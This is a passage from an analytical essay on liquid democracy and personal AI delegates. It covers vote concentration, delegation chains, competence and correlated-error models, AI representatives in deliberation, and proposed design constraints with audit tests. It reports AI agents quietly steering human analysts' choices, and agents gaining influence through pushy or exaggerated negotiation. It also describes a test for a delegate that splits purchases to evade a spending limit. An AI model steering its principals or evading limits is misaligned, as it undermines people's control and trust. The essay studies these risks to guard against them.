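The first member's expected number of votes grows in proportion to t^d, where t is the number of members and d is the fraction of newcomers who delegate. If half of them delegate, the first member can expect about 113 votes in an organization of 10,000 and about 1,130 in one of a million. The expected number for the voter with the most votes is at least as high. Gölz and colleagues also prove that, with a probability that approaches 1 as the organization grows, the largest number of votes held by one voter grows at least as fast as some fixed power of t.

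When each newcomer names two people (k = 2), the platform follows both chains to the voters at their ends and gives the newcomer's vote to whichever voter has less weight. The largest weight is about log₂ log t plus a constant, where t is the number of members. As the organization grows from 10,000 members to a million, the log₂ log t term rises only from 3.2 to 3.8.

The improvement is so large because a voter who is already heavy gains another vote only when both names lead to heavy voters. If one name in ten leads to a voter above some weight, both names do about one time in a hundred. At the next two levels up, the chance falls to roughly one in 10,000 and then one in 100 million.

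In the proof, the platform assigns each vote as its owner joins. A real platform would have everyone's names at once and would want the assignment with the smallest possible maximum weight. Finding that assignment is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it quickly in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Even guaranteeing a maximum within a factor of ½ log₂ |V| of the smallest possible is NP-hard, where |V| is the number of people who vote.

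A known algorithm comes fairly close to the best result. It first lets each member's vote split between the two names, which makes the problem easy to solve exactly, and then rounds the result so that each vote goes to one person. The largest voting weight it gives anyone is at most 1 + log |V| times the smallest maximum possible, where |V| is the number of voters. With 1,000 voters, this factor is about 8 and the other is about 5.

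These worst cases mattered little in simulations. An exact solver handled graphs as large as the biggest liquid democracies so far, and a version of the simple balancing rule performed almost as well as the solver. Letting voters name a third possible delegate added little. Choosing at random between two named delegates worked about as badly as having only one, so the benefit comes from the balancing.

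The model's weak point is its assumption about popularity. The advantage of naming two people survived in simulations with γ at 1 but disappeared at 2, because nearly 99% of delegators named the heaviest voter twice. Gölz and colleagues had no real data to show which value is realistic, since the Pirate Party's privacy officer could not share the party's records. Thousands of arrows in the ENS graph point at one address, which suggests that fame can strongly attract delegations. A personal AI delegate could help by suggesting a less famous second name, as long as the member trusts that person too.

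### When members can still step in

In that model, each member makes a fixed choice to vote or delegate. On LiquidFeedback, whenever a member votes on an issue, the software suspends that member's delegation for that issue, so no votes pass through it. In *Power in Liquid Democracy*, Grossi, Nitsche and colleagues (2026) work out how this affects voting weight.

Suppose that each link in a chain holds with probability p, meaning that the member doesn't vote and lets the delegation stand. The closest member's vote reaches the person at the end with probability p, the next one's with probability p², and so on. A chain of ℓ links therefore adds, on average,

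p + p² + … + p^ℓ = p(1 − p^ℓ)/(1 − p)

At p = 0.5, a ten-link chain adds 0.999 votes, not ten. Ten people who delegate directly to the same person add five. The result depends heavily on how often members vote for themselves:

| Share of issues on which each member votes | Votes added by a ten-link chain | Limit for an endless chain | Votes added by ten direct delegations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 1 | 5 |
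| 20% | 3.6 | 4 | 8 |
| 10% | 5.9 | 9 | 9 |
| 1% | 9.5 | 99 | 9.9 |

Grossi and Nitsche (2026), in *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns*, conclude that chains help limit power. Even in the bottom row, an endless chain leaves the final voter with an average of 100 votes, less than 1% of the votes in an organization with more than 10,000 members. They see direct delegations as the greater danger, which is consistent with the DAOs' star-shaped graphs.

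The averages are reassuring only if members decide independently when to vote for themselves. Suppose that all ten people in a chain vote on the half of issues that make headlines and ignore the rest. Each still votes half the time, but on every issue they ignore, their votes all pass to the person at the end, who casts 11. The chain now adds five votes on average instead of one, and all of that extra weight falls on the issues the ten members ignore.

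A rate of 50% is also optimistic. Only 1,156 of the Pirate Party's registered users voted more than 100 times, although the platform handled 6,517 proposals. Many of them weren't active for the whole period, but most members' rates were probably closer to the bottom of the table than the top.

AI delegates could raise or lower these rates. Buterin's voting agents would leave everyone with a weight of one, but if a platform recorded their votes as full participation, the records would not show whether people are paying attention. Members may stop looking if their software only manages delegations and reports that all is well. If the rate fell from 20% to 1%, the limit for an endless chain would rise from 4 extra votes to 99. A delegate could also help raise the rate by checking how the final voter plans to vote and alerting its principal to a likely disagreement.

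None of this research measured members who had AI delegates, and the convenience of such a delegate is a reason to expect fewer members to step in. A platform should therefore count votes cast by people separately from votes cast by their AI delegates, and use only the count of people's votes to judge whether members still keep their delegates in check.

Members in the middle of a chain can also limit the power of the person at its end. Zhang and Grossi (2020), in *Power in Liquid Democracy*, consider four members with one vote each, where a proposal needs three votes to pass. They measure a member's power as the chance that the member's support turns a losing group into a winning one, counting a delegated vote only if everyone along its chain is in the group. A final voter who receives three direct delegations has a power of 1/2, but only 1/4 if the same votes arrive through a single chain.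 The two members in the middle also have 1/4 each, since either could withdraw enough votes to defeat the proposal, while the member who starts the chain has no power.

### Comparing the remedies

The obvious remedy is to cap the number of votes one person may cast, for example at 50. Behrens and colleagues, who have worked with LiquidFeedback, object that people can delegate outside the system by copying the ballot of the person they wanted. Gölz and colleagues agree and add that a cap would then reduce transparency without reducing influence. The objection assumes slightly more diligence than people have, since copying a ballot by hand takes effort on every vote. An AI delegate removes that effort. Mara could tell hers once to vote the way Chloe does, and Chloe's official weight would stay at one. A platform could ask members to declare such instructions, but it would have trouble detecting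 those who didn't.

Penalties for long chains have a different drawback. *Generalizing Liquid Democracy to Multi-Agent Delegation* (Bersetche, 2022) lets members divide a vote among several delegates, but removes a small share of it at every link. If the share is 5%, about 60% of a vote survives ten links. The penalty lets Bersetche prove that there is always an arrangement in which no member would gain by delegating differently, which the usual model can't guarantee.

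Suspendible delegations also reduce the influence of long chains, by letting members cast their own votes. A penalty on long chains instead discards part of their votes, and it falls hardest on people who named a trusted neighbor rather than a celebrity. Grossi and Nitsche argue that limits on chains may increase concentration, because members would delegate straight to whoever they expect to vote. The evidence from the DAOs is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. The Pirate Party allowed chains, and its delegation graph still became more star-shaped over time.

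Letting members name several delegates seems more promising. *Democracy for DAOs* (2025) describes how members of the Internet Computer, another blockchain, can follow the votes of a group of delegates and choose a different group for each topic. The exchange protocol 0x lets one wallet spread its voting power over several delegates. It was the only DAO in which Pahari and colleagues found delegated power to be less concentrated than direct power, though one example is weak evidence. Gölz and colleagues prefer to keep each vote whole, because a member with one representative knows whom to hold responsible, and splitting votes barely lowered the maximum weight in their simulations.

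Naming extra delegates also helps when a delegate fails to vote. Li and Pournaras (2026), in *Resilient Liquid Democracy*, simulated this with records from 20 elections in which residents chose local projects to fund. They assumed that the most popular 30% of delegates failed to vote. When each member named only one delegate, 26% of all votes went uncounted. Ranked backup delegates reduced this to 17%. When members also left a ballot of their own to use if every delegate they named failed to vote, only 3% went uncounted, and those votes belonged to the missing delegates.

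The last result assumes that everyone who delegates fills in a backup ballot, which is a lot to ask of people who delegated to save time. A personal AI delegate could draft the ballot for its principal to check, although backups that run on the same model could all fail at the same time.

Li and Pournaras would also hide all delegations until the count, so that nobody can follow the crowd or prove to a vote buyer that they delegated as promised. In a simulation based on a survey from the Swiss town of Aarau, the most popular delegate attracted 14% of first choices when delegations were hidden and 64% when they were visible and simulated voters strongly favored popular delegates. Nobody has yet measured how strongly real members favor popular delegates. Hiding delegations also means that delegates don't learn whom they represent until it is too late to consult them.

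Expiry dates are the least studied of these remedies. The nearest examples are two DAOs, Illuvium and ParagonsDAO, whose members elect seven-person councils for six-month terms. Each councillor has one vote however many people supported them, so the system combines expiry with a strict cap. An expiry date would end ordinary delegations that people made years ago and forgot, but it would achieve little if each member's AI delegate could renew them automatically.

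For a cooperative like Mara's, two named delegates, a backup ballot, and delegations that lapse each year unless the member renews them in person look like the best starting point. These measures don't rely on a cap that is easy to evade, and they don't reduce the weight of any vote.

### What a chain does to consent

Even when no one gains too much weight, a chain can pass a vote to someone its owner would reject. Brill and colleagues place the six members in their example on a political scale from 0 to 1, with Ana at 0.2, Chloe at 0.4, Dan at 0.5 and Eva at 0.6. Dan accepts anyone within 0.25 of himself, so Chloe and Eva, who are equally close to him, both seem good choices. But Chloe rarely votes, and if Dan named her, his vote would go on to Ana 64% of the times that he didn't vote himself. Dan trusts Chloe and Chloe trusts Ana, but Ana is too far from Dan, and he would rather lose his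 vote than have her cast it. Naming Chloe therefore leaves him hardly better off than naming nobody.

Agreement can fade quickly along a delegation chain. In the Pirate Party, members had voted the same way as their future delegates 61% of the time, compared with 51% for two random members. If disagreements at each link were independent, a member would agree with a delegate's delegate on 0.61² + 0.39², or about 52%, of yes-or-no votes, barely more than with a random member. Members may have chosen delegates for their judgment instead of their opinions, but it isn't obvious that consenting to a delegate's judgment includes consenting to their judgment about whom else to trust.

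People can also give away votes as a side effect of another decision. Curve, a blockchain exchange, shares its profits with people who lock up their tokens for up to four years. Many avoid the wait by handing their tokens to a company called Convex, which locks them, passes on most of the profits and keeps the voting rights. Pahari and colleagues found that Convex held 53% of Curve's voting power. Convex's customers agreed to give up their votes, but presumably did so for the profits.

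The same problems arise when one AI delegate passes a task to another. Suppose Mara lets her delegate spend €200 on a birthday dinner, and it assigns the food to a catering agent and the decorations to a shopping agent. Agency law traditionally lets an agent appoint a substitute only with the principal's permission, which can be implied if the task obviously requires a substitute. Mara would expect her delegate to deal with a caterer, but she might not expect it to give the caterer's software access to her messages, and nothing in her request suggests she agreed to that.

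A task is also easier to distort than a vote, which reaches the end of a chain unchanged. If the delegate tells both agents that the budget is €200, each can stay within the limit and Mara could still pay €400. The delegate should divide the budget between them, so that the permissions it grants never add up to more than its own. Instructions can also disappear when one agent summarizes them for the next. If each handover preserves "no nuts" 95% of the time, the warning will remain after four handovers only about 81% of the time. Sending Mara's original words along with every summary would avoid most of this loss.

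Withdrawing consent is harder too. Until a poll closes, a member can take back a delegated vote by voting directly, however long the chain. But if Mara cancels the dinner, the message has to reach every agent working on it, and one may already have paid a deposit. Each agent should therefore know whose task it is carrying out and check that it still has permission before spending money.

Gölz and colleagues defend long voting chains by arguing that each member personally trusts the next and that anyone along the way can withdraw. That personal trust is missing when a delegate picks a catering agent for its price and availability. Mara can supply some of it by approving the kinds of agents her delegate may use and what each may see. Her delegate should ask her again before a task goes to any other kind of agent.

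## Judging group decisions made through delegates

Members can approve every delegation in a chain and still get a worse decision than if they had all voted themselves. What counts as worse depends on the question. If Mara's cooperative asks whether its boiler will last another winter, one answer is correct and a good voting system should usually produce it, but there is no correct color to paint the stairwell. Most of the mathematics of delegation deals with questions that have a correct answer.

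### Finding a correct answer

In the standard model, members vote on a question with two answers, one of them correct. Member i votes correctly with a fixed probability pᵢ, called the member's competence, and one member's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. Each final voter casts their full voting weight, and the majority of votes decides.

Suppose 101 members are each right 60% of the time. On average about 61 of them vote correctly, and the number rarely falls as low as 50, so the majority is right about 98% of the time. Now suppose one member is right 70% of the time, and the other hundred all delegate to her. Each has delegated to someone better informed, but the group is now right only 70% of the time.

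Far fewer delegations can also make the group less accurate. If ten members delegate to the expert, the group is right about 93% of the time, and if twenty do, about 79%. With fifty delegations she has a majority on her own. When voters err independently, the best weight for each is proportional to ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the voter's probability of being right. This gives the expert about 2.1 times the weight of an ordinary member, so one delegated vote in addition to her own is about right.

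Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2018), in *Liquid Democracy*, ask whether any delegation rule is reliably better than direct voting. A rule's gain is the probability that the group is right with delegation minus the probability that it is right when everyone votes directly. A rule does no harm if, for any margin we fix in advance, every large enough group loses less accuracy than that margin. It has positive gain if it makes at least some groups more accurate. A rule that forbids all delegation does no harm but has no positive gain, so a useful rule has to pass both tests. Because the no-harm test covers only large enough groups, a rule can pass it and still make a cooperative of 40 people less accurate.

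### An impossibility theorem and a rebuttal

Kahng and colleagues prove that no delegation rule can pass both tests if it is local, meaning that members decide by looking only at the people they know. The result holds even though they assume that members delegate only to people who are better informed, which should favor delegation.

The problem is roughly that members can't see what everyone else is doing. Suppose the rule tells people to delegate whenever they know someone better informed. This can work well in a group whose members know many different experts. But if everyone knows only the same expert, she gets every vote. Members can't tell which kind of group they are in, so a rule that forbids delegation to protect the second group also forbids it in the first, where it would have helped.

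A central authority can avoid this because it sees the whole delegation graph. Kahng and colleagues designed a non-local rule that outperforms direct voting, but it requires a cap on voting weight that grows more slowly than the square root of log n, where n is the number of members. For 10,000 members, that square root is only about 3.

Halpern, Halpern and colleagues reply in *In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (2021) that delegation can regulate itself without a central authority. They show that a delegation rule does no harm if the largest share of votes held by any one person shrinks toward zero as the group grows, and if delegation raises the average competence behind each vote by some fixed amount.

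To see why both conditions matter, suppose a group has 10,000 members who are each right 48% of the time. Direct voting almost always gives the wrong answer. If delegation leaves 2,500 final voters, each with four votes and right 52% of the time, the group is right about 98% of the time. If it leaves 25 equally competent final voters with 400 votes each, the group is right only about 58% of the time.

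Halpern and colleagues prove that several kinds of delegation meet both conditions. In one, each member delegates with a fixed probability to a randomly chosen person who is more competent. In another, less competent members delegate more often but choose anyone at random. The results don't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the assumptions differ:

| | Kahng and colleagues | Halpern and colleagues |
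|---|---|---|
| Whom members can choose | People they know, in any network | Anyone in the group |
| How they choose | By any rule that uses only local information | Partly at random |
| Members' competence | Any values, including the least favorable | Random draws from one distribution |
| What "no harm" requires | Safety in every large group | Safety in large groups with high probability |

The rebuttal depends largely on members choosing delegates at random. If they could all find the single most competent person and delegated to her, they would be back to one expert with every vote. Getting better at finding competent delegates can therefore make the group's decisions worse. Thousands of AI delegates that consult the same ratings would very likely choose the same person. Members of ENS could also choose almost anyone, yet one delegate ended up with half of all delegated power, so I would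 not rely on the rebuttal for groups like that.

Other critics doubt that people delegate to the better informed. *A Contribution to the Defense of Liquid Democracy* (Butterworth and Booth, 2023) describes an argument by Caragiannis and Micha that someone who is usually wrong will regard a well-informed person as badly misinformed, and so prefer a delegate who shares the error. Butterworth and Booth answer that most people choose delegates by reputation, long before they have a view on the issue. They estimate that about 90% of delegations are made this way, but they extrapolate from Pirate Party data that don't record when or why members delegated. An AI delegate could easily bring the problem back. If it picks a human representative by comparing voting records with its principal's, it will match people who are often wrong with others who are wrong in the same way.

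### How much people delegate

*Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (Mooers, Campbell and colleagues, 2022; revised June 2026) tests delegation with real people. It also proves a theorem about a model in which everyone wants the correct answer, known experts are at least as well informed as anyone else, and the least informed members are barely more accurate than a coin flip. If members choose well, some delegation always improves on having everyone vote, though the best amount is small.

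In the first experiment, 300 participants, mostly students, guessed whether a prize was in a green or a purple box. Each received a hint and knew how reliable it was. Experts' hints were right 70% of the time, and other people's between 50% and 70%. Non-experts could vote or delegate to an expert. In other rounds, they could vote or abstain. The theory gives these targets:

| | Five members, one expert | Fifteen members, three experts |
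|---|---|---|
| Correct if everyone votes | 71.7% | 83.2% |
| Correct with the best use of delegation | 73.1% | 84.3% |
| Correct with the best use of abstention | 72.4% | 84.9% |
| Share of non-experts who should delegate | 22% | 16% |
| Share of non-experts who should abstain | 40% | 40% |

Participants delegated two to three and a half times as often as they should have, but abstained about as often as they should. The systems usually produced the same decision, and the differences in raw accuracy were too small to be statistically significant. Mooers and colleagues therefore resampled the data to simulate each experiment 100,000 times and looked only at cases where the systems produced different decisions. Having everyone vote beat delegation in about 70% of the simulated experiments with groups of five and 67% with groups of fifteen, but it beat abstention in only 44% and 31%, respectively.

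The second experiment removed the stated probabilities, which might have invited people to compare themselves with the expert. In it, 550 online participants watched 300 moving dots for one second and reported whether a small fraction of them was drifting left or right. The experts were the fifth of each group who had been most accurate on recent attempts. Delegation again did worse than having everyone vote, in 87% to 97% of the simulated experiments, depending on group size. Having everyone vote also beat abstention in 58% of them with groups of five and 69% with groups of fifteen, but in only 48% with a group of 125. Participants estimated their own accuracy well but overestimated the experts' accuracy, putting it at about 70% when it was 59% to 63%.

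Mooers and colleagues suspect that people compare themselves with the expert and forget that others are doing the same. Even participants whose hints were at least 65% reliable delegated 37% of the time in groups of five, but abstained only 9% of the time. Mooers and colleagues also describe a more encouraging experiment by Berinsky and colleagues, in which participants knew each other and chose their own delegates for general-knowledge questions. They tended to choose more competent people, but delegation didn't make the groups significantly more accurate, and the sample was small.

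An AI delegate could calculate the best delegation rate, but that rate doesn't determine whether it should delegate its own principal's vote. If every delegate receives the same information and reasons in the same way, all of them may delegate or none. To reach the best rate, they would have to randomize. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) tested whether agents can do this. Each agent chose whether to participate, without communicating, and the group's goal was for a set fraction to do so. According to the title, shared inputs undermined the agents' collective random choice. A platform can avoid the problem by drawing lots with an ordinary random number generator.

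Abstaining is a simpler option for a delegate that doesn't know the answer to a factual question. It leaves the decision to everyone who votes and doesn't add to any one person's voting weight. Under Buterin's proposal, an unsure agent instead guesses on matters it considers minor.

### When voters err together

All these results assume that voters make their mistakes independently. In practice, people often rely on the same news report or security audit. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) models this with a public signal that arrives after members have delegated but before anyone votes. The signal has two possible values, and each voter's competence can differ between them.

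Suppose both values of the signal are equally likely. One voter is always right under the first value and right 40% of the time under the second, for an average of 70%. Everyone else is right 60% of the time under either value. If members delegate to the person with the highest average, the group is right 70% of the time. Direct voting in a large group would almost always be right, so delegating by average competence does harm here. The harm doesn't depend on the signal, since an independent expert who was right 70% of the time would do just as badly if given every vote. But the signal makes the danger harder to see in advance, because a group that faces the second value is right only 40% of the time.

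Their other example shows the effect of correlation more clearly. Half the members are steady, with a competence of 60% under either value. The other half are volatile, with a competence of 30% under one value and 100% under the other. The volatile members have the higher average, 65%, but under the first value most of them are wrong at the same time. The group's average then falls to 45% and the majority is wrong, so direct voting is right only about half the time. If each volatile member delegates to a different steady member, the group is right almost always, even though every delegated vote goes to someone with a lower average.

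Correlation can do harm even when votes are not highly concentrated. Suppose instead that 80% of the members are steady and 20% are volatile. The group's average accuracy is then 54% under the bad value and 68% under the good one, so direct voting in a large group is right nearly every time. Now suppose each volatile member receives four steady members' votes, because the volatile members have the better average record. Nobody casts more than five votes, but the group is wrong whenever the bad value occurs, which is half the time.

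Gilbert and colleagues propose that members delegate only to people who are better than they are under both values. This rule is safe wherever the corresponding rule for independent voters is safe and still works with fewer delegates to choose from, but it can leave members with nobody to choose. A looser version accepts delegates who are much better under one value and only slightly worse under the other, but it needs further limits on voting weight. Both versions assume that members know how others would perform in each situation. For an AI delegate, a tester could at least measure accuracy separately on ordinary and misleading proposals, because a single average can hide important failures on either kind.

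### Votes without a correct answer

When members vote on what they want, an expert can't be right on their behalf, so a delegate's competence has to mean its match rate, which is how often it votes as its principal would have voted. The group's decision also needs a new standard, and Li and Pournaras use the result that the full electorate would have reached without delegation. By this standard, delegation does no harm if it leaves that result unchanged.

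One study applies its method to the vote on local projects in Aarau, using 222 survey respondents. When the half with less expertise abstains, a free clothes exchange and a boule project, which get 64% of their points from that half, lose their funding to two projects that get only 26% of their points from it. Leaving the decision to well-informed people can change whose wishes count, even when they make no mistakes. Abstention did well in the box experiments, but it is a poor choice for a delegate whose principal has a preference.

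Condorcet's arithmetic does carry over if delegates' errors are independent. Suppose 10,000 members would vote 5,200 to 4,800 for a proposal, and each has an AI delegate that misreads its principal one time in ten. The expected number of "yes" votes is

0.9 × 5,200 + 0.1 × 4,800 = 5,160

The standard deviation is 30 votes, and the majority is more than five standard deviations from being lost, so it almost surely stands. The misreadings shrink the lead without reversing it, because they change nearly as many votes from "no" to "yes" as the other way around.

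Now suppose the delegates all run on one model, which misinterprets a clause about fees. As a result, the delegates of a tenth of the members who support the proposal vote "no", while every other delegate votes correctly. The "yes" count is 0.9 × 5,200, or 4,680, and the proposal fails.

| | Independent misreadings | Shared error |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" members whose delegates vote "no" | 520 | 520 |
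| "No" members whose delegates vote "yes" | 480 | 0 |
| "Yes" votes | 5,160 | 4,680 |
| Match rate | 90% | 94.8% |
| Outcome | Passes | Fails |

The delegates with the shared error have the higher match rate but still reverse the result. Both sets of delegates misread the same number of "yes" members as "no", but when errors are independent, 480 misreadings in the other direction offset enough of these to preserve the outcome. An overall match rate doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error, so an auditor would have to count misreadings in each direction separately.

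Every delegate in this example has a weight of one, so capping voting weight or shortening delegation chains would have no effect. The proposal loses its majority if the error affects just 200 "yes" members, or about 4% of them. Variety among models helps because, if "yes" members are spread evenly across providers, a model that misreads a tenth of the "yes" members who use it can flip this vote only if more than about 38% of all members use it.

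Errors don't all have to point the same way, either. Keep the 10% error rate in both directions, but suppose that any two delegates' errors have a correlation of 0.01 in the direction they push the vote. The standard deviation grows from 30 votes to

√(10,000 × 0.09 × (1 + 9,999 × 0.01)) ≈ 301

The proposal is expected to clear the halfway mark by only 160 votes, so it would lose roughly 30% of the time if the total follows a bell curve. A researcher comparing a few dozen pairs of delegates could not detect a correlation that small.

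Small groups have less protection even from independent errors. If a cooperative's members would vote 26 to 24, and each delegate votes as its member would 90% of the time, the majority's choice wins only about 56% of the time. Members of small groups are better off casting close votes themselves.

Comparing a delegate's votes with final results can also make it look more representative than it is. *DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) reports strong agreement between a single AI voter's choices on 3,383 proposals and the actual outcomes in eight DAOs. But the agent chose the options it predicted would maximize the organization's long-term growth, not those that members wanted, and its prompt included data on how the voting had gone. Even an agent that matched every outcome would fail to represent the losing voters. In the vote of 5,200 to 4,800, an agent that voted "yes" would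 match the outcome and misrepresent 48% of the members.

### AI representatives that deliberate

Besides voting, delegates can discuss a question and write a compromise, which gives them more ways to serve their principals or distort the result. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested such delegates with 746 Americans. The task was to divide a budget among four AI safety priorities, so more money for one meant less for the others.

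Each participant tried three arrangements, in random order and on different topics. In one, they joined a discussion themselves with four AI agents playing other people. In another, an agent interviewed them and then represented them in the same kind of discussion. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget alone. On a ten-point scale, participants rated the direct discussion 7.6, the representative 6.9 and the single AI 6.1.

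Anthis and colleagues report that representatives closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in fairness. The remaining difference in fairness was not statistically significant. The 68% figure matches the questionnaire that followed each process, but representatives closed only about 58% of the satisfaction gap when participants compared all three processes side by side, and about 40% in ratings given during the discussions.

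Participants mostly felt that their agents had represented them accurately. But "direct participation" meant one person talking to four machines, and some found it hard to keep up. The experiment did not compare being represented by an agent with meeting other people, although participants split evenly when asked which they would prefer. The outcome had no consequences for them, so the results are weak evidence of how they would feel if an agent had given away money they needed.

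Discussion changed participants' own preferred budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part directly and 13.9 when an agent represented them. This complicates the standard that Li and Pournaras use, because members' wishes before and after a discussion can differ by more than the lead in a close vote. An agent that faithfully follows an interview held before the meeting may no longer represent its principal by the end. It could report the main arguments to its principal and ask again before the final vote.

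A separate experiment shows how unequal the agents' influence can be. Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 discussions among agents representing invented people and randomly varied the instructions each agent received. They measured each agent's influence by how close the final budget came to what the person it represented had wanted. If someone wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 25 for each, the differences add up to 40. Subtracting half of that from 100 gives a similarity of 80.

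People got closer to their preferred budgets when their agents wrote longer messages, cooperated less or asked for specific numbers. Exaggerating the numbers helped less than stating them honestly. Agents that spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 had more influence, while those running on Mistral Large had less. Whether an agent argued from logic or from personal stories made no significant difference.

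Each of these agents had one place in the discussion, just as each delegate in the 10,000-member example had one vote, but this didn't give their principals equal influence. Someone who can write a pushy prompt or pay for a better model gains influence that a vote count wouldn't show. The participants seemed aware of this, as 80% were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation and one complained that "my agent was steamrolled". Fixed message lengths and a rotating speaking order would remove some of the advantage. Requiring everyone to use the same model would also reduce it, but would make shared errors more likely.

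Conversation among agents may produce shared errors. Anthis and colleagues cite research in which agents assigned different political positions drifted toward their model's own leanings as they debated. In an earlier test by Anthis and colleagues, agents wrote policy statements instead of dividing a budget, and they reached agreement at the earliest possible round in all 1,000 discussions. The statements may have been excellent, but more likely they were too vague for anyone to object to.

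Blandness was also a problem on Habermolt, a public platform on which AI representatives propose and rank statements for their principals. Low and Duys, who built it, compare the process in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* to a popularity contest that favors statements nobody minds. They also found that the interview can shape the opinion it is supposed to record. In their example, asking a parent about the mental health of young users makes the parent more likely to favor banning social media for under-15s, while asking about the state's right to make such decisions for teenagers makes the same parent more likely to oppose the ban. If every representative opens with the same question, it will push thousands of principals in the same direction. Varying the opening question at random would make much of this bias cancel out across principals.

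Habermolt lets people correct what their agents said and recalculates the result when they do. Getting people to come back was at least as hard as representing them. Low and Duys tried emailing each person about the position they were most likely to disagree with. This makes good use of people's limited attention, but it depends on the agent recognizing its own likely mistakes. Low and Duys warn that if people don't return, the agents will come to reflect the company behind the model, and everyone who uses the model will start to sound alike.

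### Standing in for absent members

The case for AI delegates is easier to make when the person represented would otherwise not vote. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025) studies groups that make a long series of decisions. Under ordinary majority rule, the 4,800 members in our example could lose every vote for years. Perpetual voting rules prevent this by giving more influence to people who have often lost.

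These rules can go wrong when members miss votes. One of them gives members more voting weight after every decision they didn't approve of. An absent member's ballot is empty, so they gain weight each time, even if they would have liked the result. When they return, they have far more weight than someone who attended and lost half the time.

Shah and colleagues give each absent member a delegate that has learned from that member's earlier ballots. Every option has a score on features such as cost and feasibility. The delegate estimates how much the member cares about each feature, and it approves any option whose weighted total exceeds the member's estimated threshold. It casts only that member's vote and can't pass it on.

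In one simulation, 20 voters, 14 in a majority group and 6 in a minority, chose among five options in each of 50 rounds. Absences generally made influence less equal and left some voters waiting longer for a result they approved of. With delegates, both measures were usually close to their levels under full attendance. The benefit held until voters missed more than about half the votes, after which the delegates had too few ballots to learn from. People who vote least therefore get the least reliable delegates, though they are the most likely to want one.

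The simulation's conditions favor the delegates. Its voters have stable tastes and choose using the same kind of formula that the delegates fit to their ballots. Shah and colleagues also check whether delegates distort the results, but the test is easy to pass because they count a round as undistorted if its outcome matches either the full vote or the vote without the absentees. Most importantly, each delegate learns only from its own principal and each voter's choices vary independently, so the errors tend to cancel out. A language model that filled in for all the absent members would apply its own assumptions to every ballot it cast, and if attendance were low, there would be few real votes to outweigh them.

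## Writing the design constraints and testing a delegate against them

A cooperative could notice that one model had filled in most of its missing ballots only if it recorded which model cast each vote, and an ordinary count leaves that out. Requiring such a record is the last of eight constraints that follow from the evidence so far:

1. The delegate acts unasked only on rankings that hold in every condition on record or that its principal has confirmed, because a ranking that flips with the hour doesn't show what she wants.
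2. It shows her the preferences it has inferred, in a form she can correct, because only she can say which of her habits she endorses.
3. It keeps its own defaults and actions out of its evidence, since it would otherwise learn partly from itself.
4. It never lets a trait it has inferred override a goal she has stated. What she can afford is not evidence of what she wants to pay.
5. It acts only under a permission for that kind of task, with a limit, an expiry date and an easy way to revoke it, because predicting her consent is not the same as having it.
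6. Within that permission, it asks when the expected gain from her answer exceeds the cost of interrupting her, since one wrong nonrefundable booking can cost more than many questions.
7. It passes a task onward only if she has allowed that, and it keeps a record of the chain that she can read. Otherwise she may end up depending on agents she never chose.
8. The platform that counts votes reports voting weight by underlying model as well as by account, because thousands of accounts with one vote each can share one error.

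Each of these design constraints has drawbacks. An auditor can test a delegate against most of them using invented people, whose preferences the auditor already knows.

### Tests of what the delegate learns

To check the rule about rankings, an auditor could write two order histories, one in which a person always picks curry over noodles and one in which the same person picks noodles on Fridays. The delegate should order curry without asking in the first case and ask in the second.

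A delegate that passes will act less often, especially when it is new. To be 95% confident that someone picks soup less than 10% of the time, it needs to see 29 menus that offered soup, with her choosing something else every time. It needs another 29 for each additional condition that matters, such as time of day. A history of 80 night orders and 20 morning orders has too few morning orders.

Mara could fill the gap by confirming in one sentence that she never wants soup, but the delegate can influence what she confirms. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts study a data set with an AI coding agent and then make a policy recommendation. At four points in the analysis, and again for the recommendation, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favor. The analysts didn't know this. On the four analytical decisions,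 they went with the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The agent's push on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But the coin flips for the four earlier decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. More than half of the analysts considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when they explained their choices. Mara knows more about her own dinner than most people know about statistical methods, so the effect is probably weaker when she picks a meal, but it could be just as strong when she votes on a boiler.

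The same coin flip is a good test of confirmations. With Mara's prior consent, the delegate randomly varies which option it recommends when it asks her a question. If the recommendations had no effect on her answers, she would usually agree with 14 to 26 of 40. If she agrees with 34, she is mostly confirming the delegate's suggestions. Asking without recommending anything avoids some of this influence, but she may have wanted the advice.

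To test the description of the user's preferences, an auditor changes one line and watches the next few decisions. Only the decisions that depend on that line should change, and the delegate should not return to the old inference after another week of orders. The auditor can also test whether people read the description by planting one false line among ten and counting how many people catch it. If most of them approve the false line, their approval of the other nine should count for little. The description also has drawbacks. Reading it takes a few minutes that people may not want to spend, and a readable page about someone's weaknesses is attractive to thieves and advertisers.

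A designer can test whether a delegate learns from its own choices by simulating a year of orders for someone who likes ramen and dumplings equally but often accepts the default. The delegate should end the year no more confident that this person prefers ramen than it was at the start. The rule against such learning limits the data, because a delegate that chooses nine in ten of Mara's dinners can learn only from the remaining tenth.

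The auditor can test the rule about stated goals by reusing the check for steering, in which a request for the cheapest flight should get the same answer whatever the person's profile. The rule's drawback is that people word goals badly, so the cheapest flight may have a layover nobody would want.

### Tests of authority

Limits tend to fail at their edges, so if Mara's limit is €15, an auditor should try one order for €14.90 and another for €15.10. The auditor should also try two €14 orders ten minutes apart, to catch a delegate that splits purchases to stay under the limit. Other orders should be tried the day after the permission expires and the minute after Mara revokes it.

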